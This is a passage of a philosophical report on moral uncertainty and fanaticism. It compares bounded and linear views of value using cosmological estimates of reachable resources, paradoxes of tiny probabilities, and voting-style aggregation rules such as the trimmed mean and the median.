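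The broad version gives a different reply because it accounts for how stakes vary between decisions. Suppose a person expects to make 100 choices between two options each. On Dudeism, they all matter equally, because one option is always more relaxing. On a simplified version of Singer's view, only one matters, because only one affects strangers. Averaged over all the choices, the variance on Singer's view is a hundredth of the variance on Dudeism, so the method multiplies the values on Singer's view by ten. In the choice that affects strangers, the reason to help is then ten times as strong as the reason to relax, and helping is better if she has more than about 9% credence in Singer's view.

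This reply works only because the simplified view demands so little. On Singer's actual view, nearly every choice matters, because almost any spare money or time could go to people in need. If all 100 choices matter equally on both theories, the two theories have equal influence in every choice, and Baker's conclusion still holds. The method gives a theory more influence in the choices where it has more at stake, but no extra influence for having more at stake overall.

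For the bounded and linear views, this insensitivity is less clearly a fault. As with bargaining, it is an advantage if the two views' stakes can't be compared, and a serious drawback if they can.

Baker also overstates how well normalisation avoids fanaticism. He thinks its drawbacks are too great, but it also solves the problem only partly. When q was one in a billion, a person with only 1% credence in the linear view had a break-even chance of 0.008, so she would give up a guaranteed utopia for a 1% chance of a best feasible future. Normalisation gives this kind of boost to any theory whose value lies almost entirely in very rare outcomes, unless the person's weights also include still rarer and better outcomes that reduce it.

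Baker concludes that people want a rule that is sensitive to stakes but not fanatical, and that it is hard to see how maximising expected choiceworthiness could be such a rule. He suggests that rules with a different structure, such as following one's favourite theory or the moral parliament, might do better. But these also have trouble on his own test. Someone with 51% credence in Dudeism who follows her favourite theory should go bowling, however much is at stake on Singer's view. In a parliament, the delegates for Singer's view could at least let her bowl on most nights in exchange for control of her bank account.

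## 2020 to 2025: Where bounded value runs out, compared with what can be reached

This report has so far used a placeholder value of 10²⁰ for the reach ratio R, which is the resources humanity could ever use divided by the saturation scale s. Cosmologists can estimate the resources to within a few powers of ten, but choosing s is a moral judgement, and defensible choices can change R by a factor of about 10²⁹.

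### How much humanity could reach

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star can support ten billion people, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people at a time. It could hold many more simulated minds. Bostrom assumed that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. He meant these as cautious estimates, since the supercluster is only a small part of what humanity might settle. He left out the rest because other civilisations may get there first.

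Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal sent from Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion of space is accelerating. He calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of that range.

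Speed matters more than any of these differences. Spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as spacecraft travelling close to it, because volume rises with the cube of distance. Waiting a million years to leave would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. If travel between groups of galaxies proved impossible, humanity could reach only the 55 galaxies of its Local Group. Ord warns that all his limits assume the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and there is some evidence against the standard model that predicts this.

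Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value at stake in any decision is finite, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, but in that time humanity could at most spread across the Milky Way. Even if the galaxy's whole mass became people who each produced $1 million a year, the return on everything humanity could invest today would average only about 0.08% a year. Physics also limits how much information fits into a region with a given radius and energy, and they put this limit at about 10¹²² bits for the reachable universe.

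This physical limit is different from the ceiling of a bounded view. On the linear view, value also stops rising when the resources run out, but until then it rises in proportion to them. Sandberg and Manheim's argument that R is finite therefore implies nothing about s. They also concede that any chance they are wrong would make the expected value of the future infinite.

### Choosing a saturation scale

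Ord gives the power available to civilisations of four sizes, from all the sunlight that Earth intercepts to all the starlight in the affectable universe. The table uses each as a possible saturation scale. A common-sense utopia is assumed to use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, which is generous, since a hundred billion people using ten times today's average would need less than 1% of it. The last column gives the credence in the linear view above which the linear part of the mixture can exceed the upper limit of the bounded part, if the two views match at small gains (k = 1).

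| Saturation scale | Power in watts | R | Bounded value of the utopia | Linear view can take over above a credence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.63 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| One star | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 |

The placeholder of 10²⁰ for R fits a saturation scale s of about one star, but the utopia in the running example uses 1.6s, which would be more than the Sun's entire output. If the utopia needs only the sunlight that reaches a planet and still has 0.8 of all possible value, R is about 3 × 10²⁹. R also depends on which resource is measured. If the ceiling is on the number of lives, simulated minds make R 10¹⁵ times larger on Bostrom's figures. If it is on stored information, the reachable universe can hold about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much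 as the Milky Way on Sandberg and Manheim's figures, compared with a ratio of 10⁹ for starlight.

The case for a low saturation scale rests on the intuitions that a hundred billion free and happy people are nearly enough and that it would be mad to risk them for a tiny chance of something larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that a ceiling that fits our ethical intuitions has to be low, but they give a reason to distrust those intuitions. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they got some particular thing, and then want more once they have it. Judgements about ideal societies may work the same way, so that someone in a poor medieval village might have put the ceiling at a village with full granaries.

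A galaxy is harder to defend as the scale at which value levels off. The best argument for a scale larger than a planet is variety. If repeated lives add less value, then value should level off only when humanity runs out of new kinds of good life. A hundred billion lives are surely too few for that, but it's hard to see why new kinds would run out after one galaxy rather than after a thousandth of a galaxy or a million galaxies.

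Bostrom points out that a theory can value diversity, which may add less and less value as the population grows, and still treat the loss of distant galaxies as an enormous waste, as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up. Such a theory combines bounded and linear value, and the linear part dominates for the same reason that linear theories dominate bounded ones, so a view is bounded overall only if it puts a ceiling on every kind of good.

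The largest scale suits someone who cares about how far humanity fulfils its potential. Her view is bounded, but value starts to level off only near the upper end of what humanity can reach. Using half of the affectable universe achieves 0.62 of the possible value on her view, compared with 0.5 on the linear view. The utopia has almost no value on either view.

A person with no credence in the linear view can still be unsure where s lies. Suppose she divides her credence equally between a planet, a galaxy and the affectable universe. If she matches the three views at the best feasible future, the break-even chance of the utopia is about 0.21, and she would need at least 79% of her credence in the planet to count the utopia as mostly-great. If she matches the views at small gains instead, the view with the largest saturation scale has by far the highest ceiling, and the break-even chance falls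 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. So to be easygoing about the future, a person who rejects the linear view must also be fairly sure that value runs out early.

### Unaffected lives and the average view

All these figures are based on a ceiling that applies only to what humanity adds. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, the good elsewhere counts toward it too. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, because the observable part has about 400 billion galaxies and measurements of its curvature suggest that the whole is at least 7.7 times larger still. If life arises in many places, at least 99% of it should be out of our reach. They are much less confident in this than in their estimate of past animals on Earth, since no one has found life beyond Earth.

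The average view is the easiest place to see what these unaffected lives do. Suppose that N lives with average well-being a exist whatever humanity does, and humanity adds n lives with average well-being w. The average over everyone is then

a + (w − a) × n/(N + n).

When n lives are added to N unaffected lives, the fraction n/(N + n) rises and levels off as n grows. The average view is therefore a bounded view, and N sets the scale at which its value levels off. While n is much smaller than N, each added life raises the average by nearly the same amount, which is why the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view when the unaffected population is large.

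In Tarsney and Thomas's example, the lives of 10¹⁷ future people depend on humanity avoiding a catastrophe. They worked it out for three numbers of unaffected lives. The sacrifices below follow from their figures for the average view.

| Unaffected lives | R for the future population | Sacrifice worth making to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 0.002% of the present generation's well-being |
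| 10¹³ | 10,000 | 4% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.001 | 200 times the present generation's well-being |

The middle row uses a low estimate of the number of past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of brain cells. A larger future population would hardly change the result in that row, because the average view is already far past its saturation scale. In the bottom row, the stakes rise in proportion to the size of the future.

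Tarsney and Thomas cite a later estimate by Bostrom that 10⁵² lives would be possible if humanity settled space, which is vastly more than the number of animals that have ever lived on Earth. Those animals may be enough to make the average view nearly linear for futures confined to Earth, but for futures as large as Bostrom's estimate, it becomes nearly linear only if there are a great many aliens.

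### Does a background always straighten the curve?

Moorhouse and MacAskill go further and treat any view that caps the value of the whole universe as linear in practice, because humanity's share covers only a short stretch of a smooth curve, which is nearly straight. Tarsney and Thomas's theorems don't settle this, because they cover average, variable value and egalitarian views but not views that cap the total amount of good.

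Suppose the good that exists elsewhere is 100 times as much as humanity could ever add, and the value of an amount of good y is y/(y + s), where s is a positive constant. The slope of this function is proportional to 1/(y + s)². As humanity goes from using its first resources to its last, y rises from 100 to 101 times the most humanity could add, so the slope falls by at most 1 − (100/101)², or about 2%. The view is therefore practically linear in this case, as claimed.

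With the formula used in the running example, the value humanity adds is

[1 − exp(−(B + x)/s)] − [1 − exp(−B/s)] = exp(−B/s) × [1 − exp(−x/s)].

The background multiplies everything by a constant, which changes no ranking of gambles. The utopia therefore still has a break-even chance of 0.8, even with 10²² s of good elsewhere.

Economists see the same difference in attitudes to money. Some people become less cautious about a $100 bet as they get richer, as on the first curve, while a person with constant absolute risk aversion treats the bet the same way whatever her wealth, as on the exponential one. A smooth curve is nearly straight only over stretches that are short compared with the distance over which it bends at that point. On the exponential curve, that distance is s everywhere, and humanity could reach 10²⁰ times as far.

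Other curves behave differently again, as this table shows for the same background.

| Value of an amount y of good | Break-even chance of the utopia with nothing elsewhere | With 10²² s of good elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| y/(y + s) | 0.62 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 − exp(−y/s) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 − exp(−y/s − y²/2s²) | 0.94 | practically 1 |
| y/s up to s, then constant | 1 | undefined, since nothing humanity does adds value |

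On the third curve, the background makes the view more easygoing, because the distance over which it bends shrinks to about 10⁻²² s.

An exception that Tarsney and Thomas found is closely related to the exponential curve. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism puts people in order from worst off to best off and gives the kth person's well-being a weight of βᵏ, for some β between 0 and 1. If everyone has a well-being of 1, a population of n people has a value of

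β(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β).

This is the running example's bounded formula multiplied by a constant, with n in place of x and 1/ln(1/β) in place of s. They prove it doesn't converge with any additive view on which it is always better for someone to be better off. It also has a consequence they call crazy. If a huge number of people have a well-being of 100, adding someone at 99.9 can make things worse, because everyone at 100 drops a place in the order and gets less weight. A ceiling on total good avoids this because it doesn't involve ranking people.

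The shape of the curve also matters when a person divides her credence between a bounded view with a whole-universe ceiling and the linear view. With y/(y + s), the two views rank nearly every gamble the same way, so neither her credences nor the exchange rate makes much difference. With the exponential curve, the exchange rate matters even more than before. If she matches the views at the very first good in the universe, the background shrinks her bounded view's stakes by a factor of exp(10²²), and the linear view determines her choices at any credence she could write down. If she matches them at a life saved today, she gets the same mixture as with k = 1. If she matches them at the best feasible future and gives them equal credence, the break-even chance is 0.40, as before.

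### Doubts about the background

The calculation for y/(y + s) treated the background as certain, but nobody knows whether there is life elsewhere. This matters because, on that curve, a best feasible future adds nearly 1 to an empty universe but only about 10⁻²⁴ to one with a background of 10²² s.

If someone is 99.9% sure of the large background and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty, nearly all the expected value of anything humanity does comes from the 0.1% case. The break-even chance of the utopia is 0.62, the same as if she were certain that humanity is alone. The view is linear in practice only if she puts the chance of an empty universe well below 10⁻²⁴. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, but that is far less confidence than linearity would require.

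Even if the universe is otherwise empty, it contains the good that has already existed on Earth. If that good amounts to 100s, the break-even chance is about 0.016 instead of 0.62. What this kind of bounded view recommends therefore depends less on how many aliens there probably are than on the smallest amount of background good that a person takes seriously. The same is true of the average view. This is one reason the animals in Earth's past are so useful to Tarsney and Thomas's argument, since hardly anyone doubts that they existed.

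### Capping only the difference humanity makes

A person can avoid these complications by putting the ceiling on humanity's own contribution. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given amount of good, and a higher chance for some amounts. Choosing the dominated prospect is hard to justify.

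To see how the violation arises, suppose the good elsewhere in the universe is equally likely to be 0 or 10s, and humanity has two options.

| | Humanity adds if there is nothing elsewhere | Humanity adds if there is 10s elsewhere | Possible totals for the universe | Expected value with a ceiling on humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady option | 2s | 2s | 2s or 12s | 0.86 |
| Uneven option | 12.5s | 0 | 12.5s or 10s | 0.50 |

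The uneven option guarantees a total of at least 10s and has an even chance of 12.5s. The steady option has only an even chance of reaching 10s and can't reach 12.5s. Anyone who thinks that more good in the universe is better should therefore prefer the uneven option. But with the ceiling on humanity's share, the steady option is better, since it ensures that humanity contributes something in either case.

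A defender can reply that the total amount of good is the wrong measure of a universe's value. If value depends on how much humans contribute, the uneven option no longer dominates. But then two universes with exactly the same happy lives can differ in value because of who lives them, which is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to be impartial.

Giving every civilisation its own ceiling and adding up the results would be more impartial. What happens elsewhere then wouldn't affect the value of what humanity does, and the theory wouldn't violate dominance by its own measure of good. But the total depends on how civilisations are counted, because dividing one into two would double its ceiling. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will permanently cut off our Local Group from all other galaxies, and that other groups will become isolated at a similar time.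 If human settlements in each group then count as separate civilisations, total value rises in proportion to the number of groups humanity has settled. This is close to the linear view, with a group of galaxies as the unit.

Sandberg and Manheim offer a different reason for ignoring what lies beyond our reach, which is that no decision can change it. This works for the linear view, on which a life adds the same value whatever exists elsewhere. It doesn't work if there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, because the unreachable lives then affect how much a reachable one adds. Tarsney and Thomas argue against ignoring what we can't reach. If an act would make the world better, that is a straightforward reason to do it. It is much harder to explain why an act should be favoured for improving the agent's own region while making the world as a whole worse.

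### Infinite worlds

The universe may also be infinite. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* calls this a reasonable default view, because there is no evidence that the universe has an edge or a shape that closes on itself. If an infinite universe also contains infinite good, a theory that puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe has a problem, because the total is already at the ceiling and nothing humanity does can change it. The linear view has a similar problem, since its total is infinite whatever anyone does.

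A natural repair is to let the background grow step by step and take the limit of the ratios between humanity's options. On the curve y/(y + s), the ratios become exactly linear in the limit. On the exponential curve, they never change, so the utopia keeps its value of 0.8. Tarsney and Thomas suggest something similar for the views they study: when infinite worlds differ only in a finite part, compare them using the additive view to which the original view converges. They caution that it is unclear how to define the average well-being of an infinite population, which a critical-level view based on that average requires.

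None of this is necessary if the ceiling applies to humanity's share. If Sandberg and Manheim are right about physics, the amount humanity adds is finite. Its value is the same whether the rest of the universe is empty, crowded or infinite.

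## 2021 to 2024: Does believing in a bound protect against tiny chances of vast value?

Someone who puts a low upper bound on the value humanity can add will refuse the opening gamble, which offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing all such gambles and accepting them both have implausible consequences.

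In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

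Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of which gambles are better must have at least one of three features.

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: for any payoff x, however good, and any chance p above zero, there is a payoff y so large that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is a payoff x and a slight drop that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
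- Intransitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. Under such a theory, for any chance of a payoff, a slightly lower chance of some larger payoff is better. A finite number of these swaps lowers the chance from 1 to any p above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

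A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when it puts no upper bound on value, and timid exactly when it does. On the bounded view in the running example, someone who starts with a common-sense utopia, which uses 1.6s of resources (s being the saturation scale), accepts the devil's first swap, because a 99.9% chance of 16s is worth 0.999 to her and the utopia is worth 0.8. She refuses the second swap, which would lower the value to 0.998. Once she is sure of at least 6.9s, no future is good enough to justify a 0.1% risk of getting nothing.

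On the linear view every swap is an improvement, but humanity would reach the limit of the universe's resources after 19 swaps if it can use 10²⁰ s. The chance of success would still be 98%. The devil could bring it down to one in a billion billion only by offering much worse terms, such as 1% more resources for a 0.9% lower chance, about 4,600 times in a row. It is far less obvious that a person should accept each of those swaps. So the paradox is most powerful for payoffs larger than humanity could ever reach, though the linear view still recommends the long shot within our universe.

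### What a bound costs

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid views make the best choice depend on distant events that nobody can influence. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) sets out the structure of their argument, which the running example's numbers can illustrate. Suppose the universe's total value has a ceiling, and what happens in a distant galaxy depends on the same chance event as the results of two options here.

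| | If the event happens (99%) | If it doesn't (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| First option adds | 1,000s | 0 |
| Second option adds | 0 | 10s |
| The distant galaxy contains | 10s | 0 |

If the galaxy were empty, the first option would be far better, with a bounded value of 0.99 against 0.01. With the galaxy as in the table, the first option leaves a 1% chance of an empty universe and is worth 0.99, while the second guarantees 10s of value somewhere and is worth 0.99995. She should therefore choose the 1% chance of adding 10s over the 99% chance of adding 1,000s. On the linear view, the galaxy makes no difference to the choice because it adds the same amount to both options. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution would also avoid this result, but it would violate stochastic dominance.

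Separability is the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant prospect to both. Together with the idea that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better, separability implies fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, partly with arguments of this kind. Russell analyses another of his arguments as resting on a reflection principle. Roughly, if a person knows she would prefer one option whatever she learned about some unknown fact, she should already prefer it.

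The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler argument. Suppose one person, chosen at random from a million, will certainly get an extra year of happy life. The alternative is a one-in-a-million chance that all million people get a year and a day. Everyone has the same chance of benefiting either way, and the alternative offers each a slightly larger benefit, so it seems better. But it very probably helps nobody. The argument works for any number of people, though on its own it supports only a weak form of fanaticism. Someone who maximises expected average welfare, with a limit on how well each life can go, could accept it.

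### What unbounded value costs

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano 2022) gives a short proof that rejecting every bound also causes problems. The proof starts with a lottery that has a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of s, a 1/8 chance of 3s, a 1/16 chance of 9s and so on, with each prize three times the last. It then replaces every result with an even chance of the next prize up or nothing. On the linear view each replacement is an improvement, because half of 3s, for example, is more than s. But the new lottery gives every prize the same probability as the old one. If improving every possible result improves a lottery, this lottery is better than itself, which is a contradiction.

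The proof doesn't assume that people have utility functions, or even that they can compare every pair of options. It does need a lottery with infinitely many prizes, and several readers objected that nobody has to have preferences about those. Christiano replies that anyone who thinks value is unbounded should give some probability to facing such a lottery, which is enough to make the expected value of every decision infinite. He thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded value. But he admits that unbounded value is a claim about what people prefer, so it isn't clear that they can drop it.

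Russell and Yoaav Isaacs reached a related result in 2021. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they showed that a fanatical person must sometimes prefer a prospect to every one of its possible outcomes. She will then sometimes pay to avoid information, because whatever she learned would disappoint her, and will sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another available series.

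Russell also uses lotteries of this kind to argue against separability. A coin is flipped until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if this happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have the same odds but create one fewer life in every case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But we can link X and Y with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one less than twice what W does, and if it lands tails they swap. Each lottery keeps its original odds, yet together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W.

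So separability in its most general form conflicts with stochastic dominance, a principle hardly anyone disputes. Russell concludes that neither Beckstead and Thomas's argument nor Wilkinson's is persuasive as it stands, though restricted versions of both can be repaired. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. If humanity's resources are finite, a supporter of the linear view can keep both separability and stochastic dominance, because the lotteries that make them conflict can't arise. But she can't be certain that those resources are finite.

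Bounding value avoids the problems with infinite lotteries. If W's prizes are 2s, 4s, 8s and so on, it is worth about 0.93 on the bounded view, the same as a guaranteed civilisation of 2.6s. But someone certain that value has a low upper bound must accept some strange recommendations about distant galaxies.

### One theory without a ceiling is enough

Few people can be certain of a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if a person handles uncertainty about value with expected utility theory, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Baker makes this the centre of his case against maximising expected choiceworthiness. With credence c in the linear view and an exchange rate of k, she prefers a chance p of a future of size x to a guaranteed utopia whenever

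c·k·p·x/s > 0.8(1 − c) + 1.6·c·k.

This slightly understates the case for the gamble, because it leaves out the gamble's value on the bounded view. The right-hand side doesn't change with x, so for any c and p above zero, a large enough x satisfies the inequality. With k = 1, a one-in-a-million credence in the linear view and a one-in-a-billion chance of success, x has to be only about 8 × 10¹⁴ s, a tiny fraction of what humanity might reach.

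MacAskill and colleagues expect the same solution to work for uncertainty about facts and about morality, so they call fanaticism "not a distinctive problem for moral uncertainty". Baker doubts that the solutions carry over so easily. Someone who gambles with her own money can have a bounded utility function, but someone who is unsure about morality has to take each theory's values as they are, and some theories' values are unbounded. She could still put a bound on her attitude to moral risk, which is a different proposal. MacAskill and colleagues may be right that moral uncertainty creates no special problem here, but that would not make believing in a bound enough to protect someone.

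### Could every serious theory have a ceiling?

A defender of the bound could insist that every theory worth including has one. Baker objects that total utilitarianism is unbounded and clearly a serious theory. He quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that one can always imagine more "sweet little orphans" who would benefit from a decision, and that the well-being of each matters as much as that of the others. A defender can construct a version of utilitarianism in which each addition to the total counts for less as the total grows, but this adds another theory to consider without ruling out the original.

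A more ambitious argument is that no serious theory is unbounded, because a theory's value function is whatever utility function a fitting person would adopt as her own, and rational people must have bounded utility functions. Baker thinks the claim about rational people is too uncertain to rule out unbounded theories. It seems rational to value every extra happy day equally and to be risk-neutral about such days. And someone who is only 99% convinced by the argument can still give the remaining 1% of her credence to unbounded theories.

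Even if every theory had a ceiling, the theory with the highest one could still dominate a decision at very low credence. Suppose someone holds the running example's bounded view but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a view that levels off at about the size of a galaxy, or 5 × 10⁹ s. If the two views agree about small gains, the break-even chance of the utopia falls from 0.8 to about 0.00016. To protect against this, she needs a single limit on the stakes of every theory she takes seriously. Amplified theories, which rank options the same way as ordinary ones but with more at stake, make such a limit hard to justify.

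### Leaving out false or unlikely theories

Under knowledge-first decision theory, people can ignore possibilities they know to be false, even ones to which they give some credence. Someone who knows that the mugger in Pascal's Mugging has no secret powers can keep her wallet. Baker argues that people can't dismiss all high-stakes moral theories this way, because nobody knows that they are all false. His examples include theories that absolutely forbid some acts, which philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe have defended, and the view that effects on the far future should govern many present choices.

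His third example is amplified theories. A theory and its amplified version give the same advice for the same reasons and are equally simple, so the usual ways of choosing between theories can't separate them. He adds an argument he credits to Sebastian Liu. Suppose an amplified theory counts as fanatical if its stakes are at least a certain multiple of the original's. Someone who rejects a theory exactly at that threshold because it is fanatical could very easily have rejected one just below it too, so her belief that the theory is false is too unreliable to be knowledge.

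Liu's argument shows less than it seems to, because it applies only to theories that are barely fanatical and leaves open whether she can know that vastly amplified theories are false. Baker's point about the usual ways of choosing between theories is stronger. Neither argument is needed for the linear view itself, because a sizeable minority of experts support it and no one claims to know that a view with that much support is false.

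She could instead ignore any possibility less likely than some threshold, such as one in a million. If she has 1% credence in the linear view, she ignores the opening gamble, because the chance that the linear view is true and the gamble succeeds is one in ten million. But she would still give up the utopia for a 0.02% chance of a best feasible future, because the combined probability is two in a million, which is above the threshold.

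Her choice also depends on how she describes the possibilities. If she notices that her linear view is really three slightly different theories with equal credence, each combined probability falls below one in a million, and she keeps the utopia after all. The same policy would also let her take 100,000 risks in a row, each with slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Together they would carry a nearly 10% chance of extinction, which is terrible on the bounded view as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further objections, including that refined versions of the policy can lead someone to make a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

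*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is sensible advice for a deathbed deal with the devil, but it is less useful here. With k = 1 and 1% credence in the linear view, that view already accounts for most of the value of any future larger than 99s. The person would have to know where decision theory starts to break down, which is what she is unsure about.

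### Infinite stakes

The problem is worse if some outcomes have infinite value. On the bounded view, an infinite future is worth no more than the ceiling. On the total view, a world with infinitely many happy people is infinitely good, and on absolutist theories a forbidden act can be infinitely bad. If a person gives some credence to an option being infinitely good and some to its being infinitely bad, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. This will be true of most or all of her options, so she cannot use the rule to choose. MacAskill and colleagues concede that, without a solution, this "simply breaks" their approach.

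One repair is to subtract each option's chance of an infinitely bad result from its chance of an infinitely good one, then pick the option with the highest difference. Baker gives a case against this rule with three options. Two each have a tiny chance of infinite good and an even tinier chance of infinite harm, and otherwise almost certainly lead to enormous suffering. The third guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of the best thing there is. The rule always picks one of the first two.

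Another repair uses surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Halving an infinite surreal number makes it smaller, and subtracting it from itself leaves zero. This makes the options comparable, but any ordinary positive probability of an infinite gain still outweighs every finite gain. Someone with 1% credence in the linear view and a one-in-a-trillion credence that humanity could create infinite value would ignore the bounded view whenever an option changed the probability of infinite value at all. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession and argue that reckless theories lead to it whether or not they rely on expected utility.

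Some people might accept all this and keep following the rule. Baker points out that their most urgent task would then be to study theories with ever higher infinite stakes, which would lead them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Normalising would restrain such theories, but it would also ignore how much is at stake according to them.

### Theories as voters

Szabo, Such and colleagues looked for rules that keep a common scale between theories but aren't fanatical in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023). They treated each theory as a voter weighted by the credence in that theory, and each rule as a way of turning the voters' scores into a ranking of the options.

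In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person who will die without help. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory that gives it a near-absolute duty to save the person it can see.

| | Utilitarian theory | Duty-based theory | Credence-weighted average |
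|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right if it maximises expected choiceworthiness, even though this conflicts with the theory in which it has nearly all its credence. It would do the same at any credence in the duty-based theory above about 0.011%.

Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if the ranking from all the theories together is the same as the ranking from that group alone, and differs from the ranking the other theories would give. A single case of dominance doesn't make a rule fanatical, since a theory with little credence may reasonably break a tie. A rule is fanatical at a credence level t, between 0 and 0.5, if for any set of theories and options we can add a dominant group with total credence of at most t. They call a rule Pascalian if it is fanatical at every such level, however small.

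They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. The proof constructs a theory whose scores for the options are so far apart that, even after being multiplied by the tiny credence in that theory, the gaps are larger than any differences in the other theories' scores. Maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst-case score across theories, is also Pascalian, because all the worst scores can come from one very pessimistic theory.

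Their first alternative is a trimmed mean. For each option, it drops the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of t, does the same with the highest-scoring theories, and adds up what is left. This rule isn't fanatical at level t or below, but it is at every level above t. Their second alternative is the median, which trims as much as possible and isn't fanatical at any level. If one theory has more than half the credence, its score is always the median, so adding a theory with less than half the credence can't change the ranking.

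Applied to the bounded and linear views with k = 1, the rules give these break-even chances for the utopia.

| Credence in the linear view | Expected choiceworthiness | Trimmed mean, t = 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.8 |
| 55% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The trimmed mean protects the bounded view completely when credence in the linear view is below 10%, and hardly at all above that. A move from 9.9% to 10.1% seems too small to change so much. The median raises the threshold to 50%, but it ignores stakes entirely. Under the median, someone with 49% credence in the linear view would turn down a 99.99% chance of a best feasible future for a guaranteed civilisation of 10s, because the guarantee is better on the bounded view by about 0.00005.

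Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They suggest that the best rule probably uses a moderate amount of trimming, but they leave open how much.

The median also doesn't protect everyone who thinks value is probably bounded. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the running example's bounded view, 30% in a bounded view that levels off at about the size of a galaxy, and 30% in the linear view. If all three views agree about small gains, the median comes from the galaxy-sized view, and the break-even chance of the utopia is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. She would therefore still take the opening gamble, despite being 70% sure that value is bounded. To refuse it under this rule, she needs more than half her credence in views with low ceilings.

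### When a bound protects

If a person maximises expected choiceworthiness without any trimming, believing in a bound fully protects her against tiny chances of vast value only if she has zero credence in the linear view and the stakes of all her other theories fall under a single low limit. Zero credence is hard to defend, and under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no later argument could raise it.

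With some credence in the linear view, she is protected only against particular gambles, and only because humanity's resources are finite. She keeps the guaranteed utopia instead of taking a chance p of a best feasible future as long as

c/(1 − c) < (0.8 − p) / [k(R·p − 1.6)],

where R is the reach ratio and p is large enough for the gamble to be better on the linear view. The table shows the highest credence in the linear view at which she still refuses, with R at the placeholder of 10²⁰.

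| Chance of a best feasible future | k = 1 | k = 10⁻¹⁵ | k = 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 44% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.08% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.007% | 87.5% |

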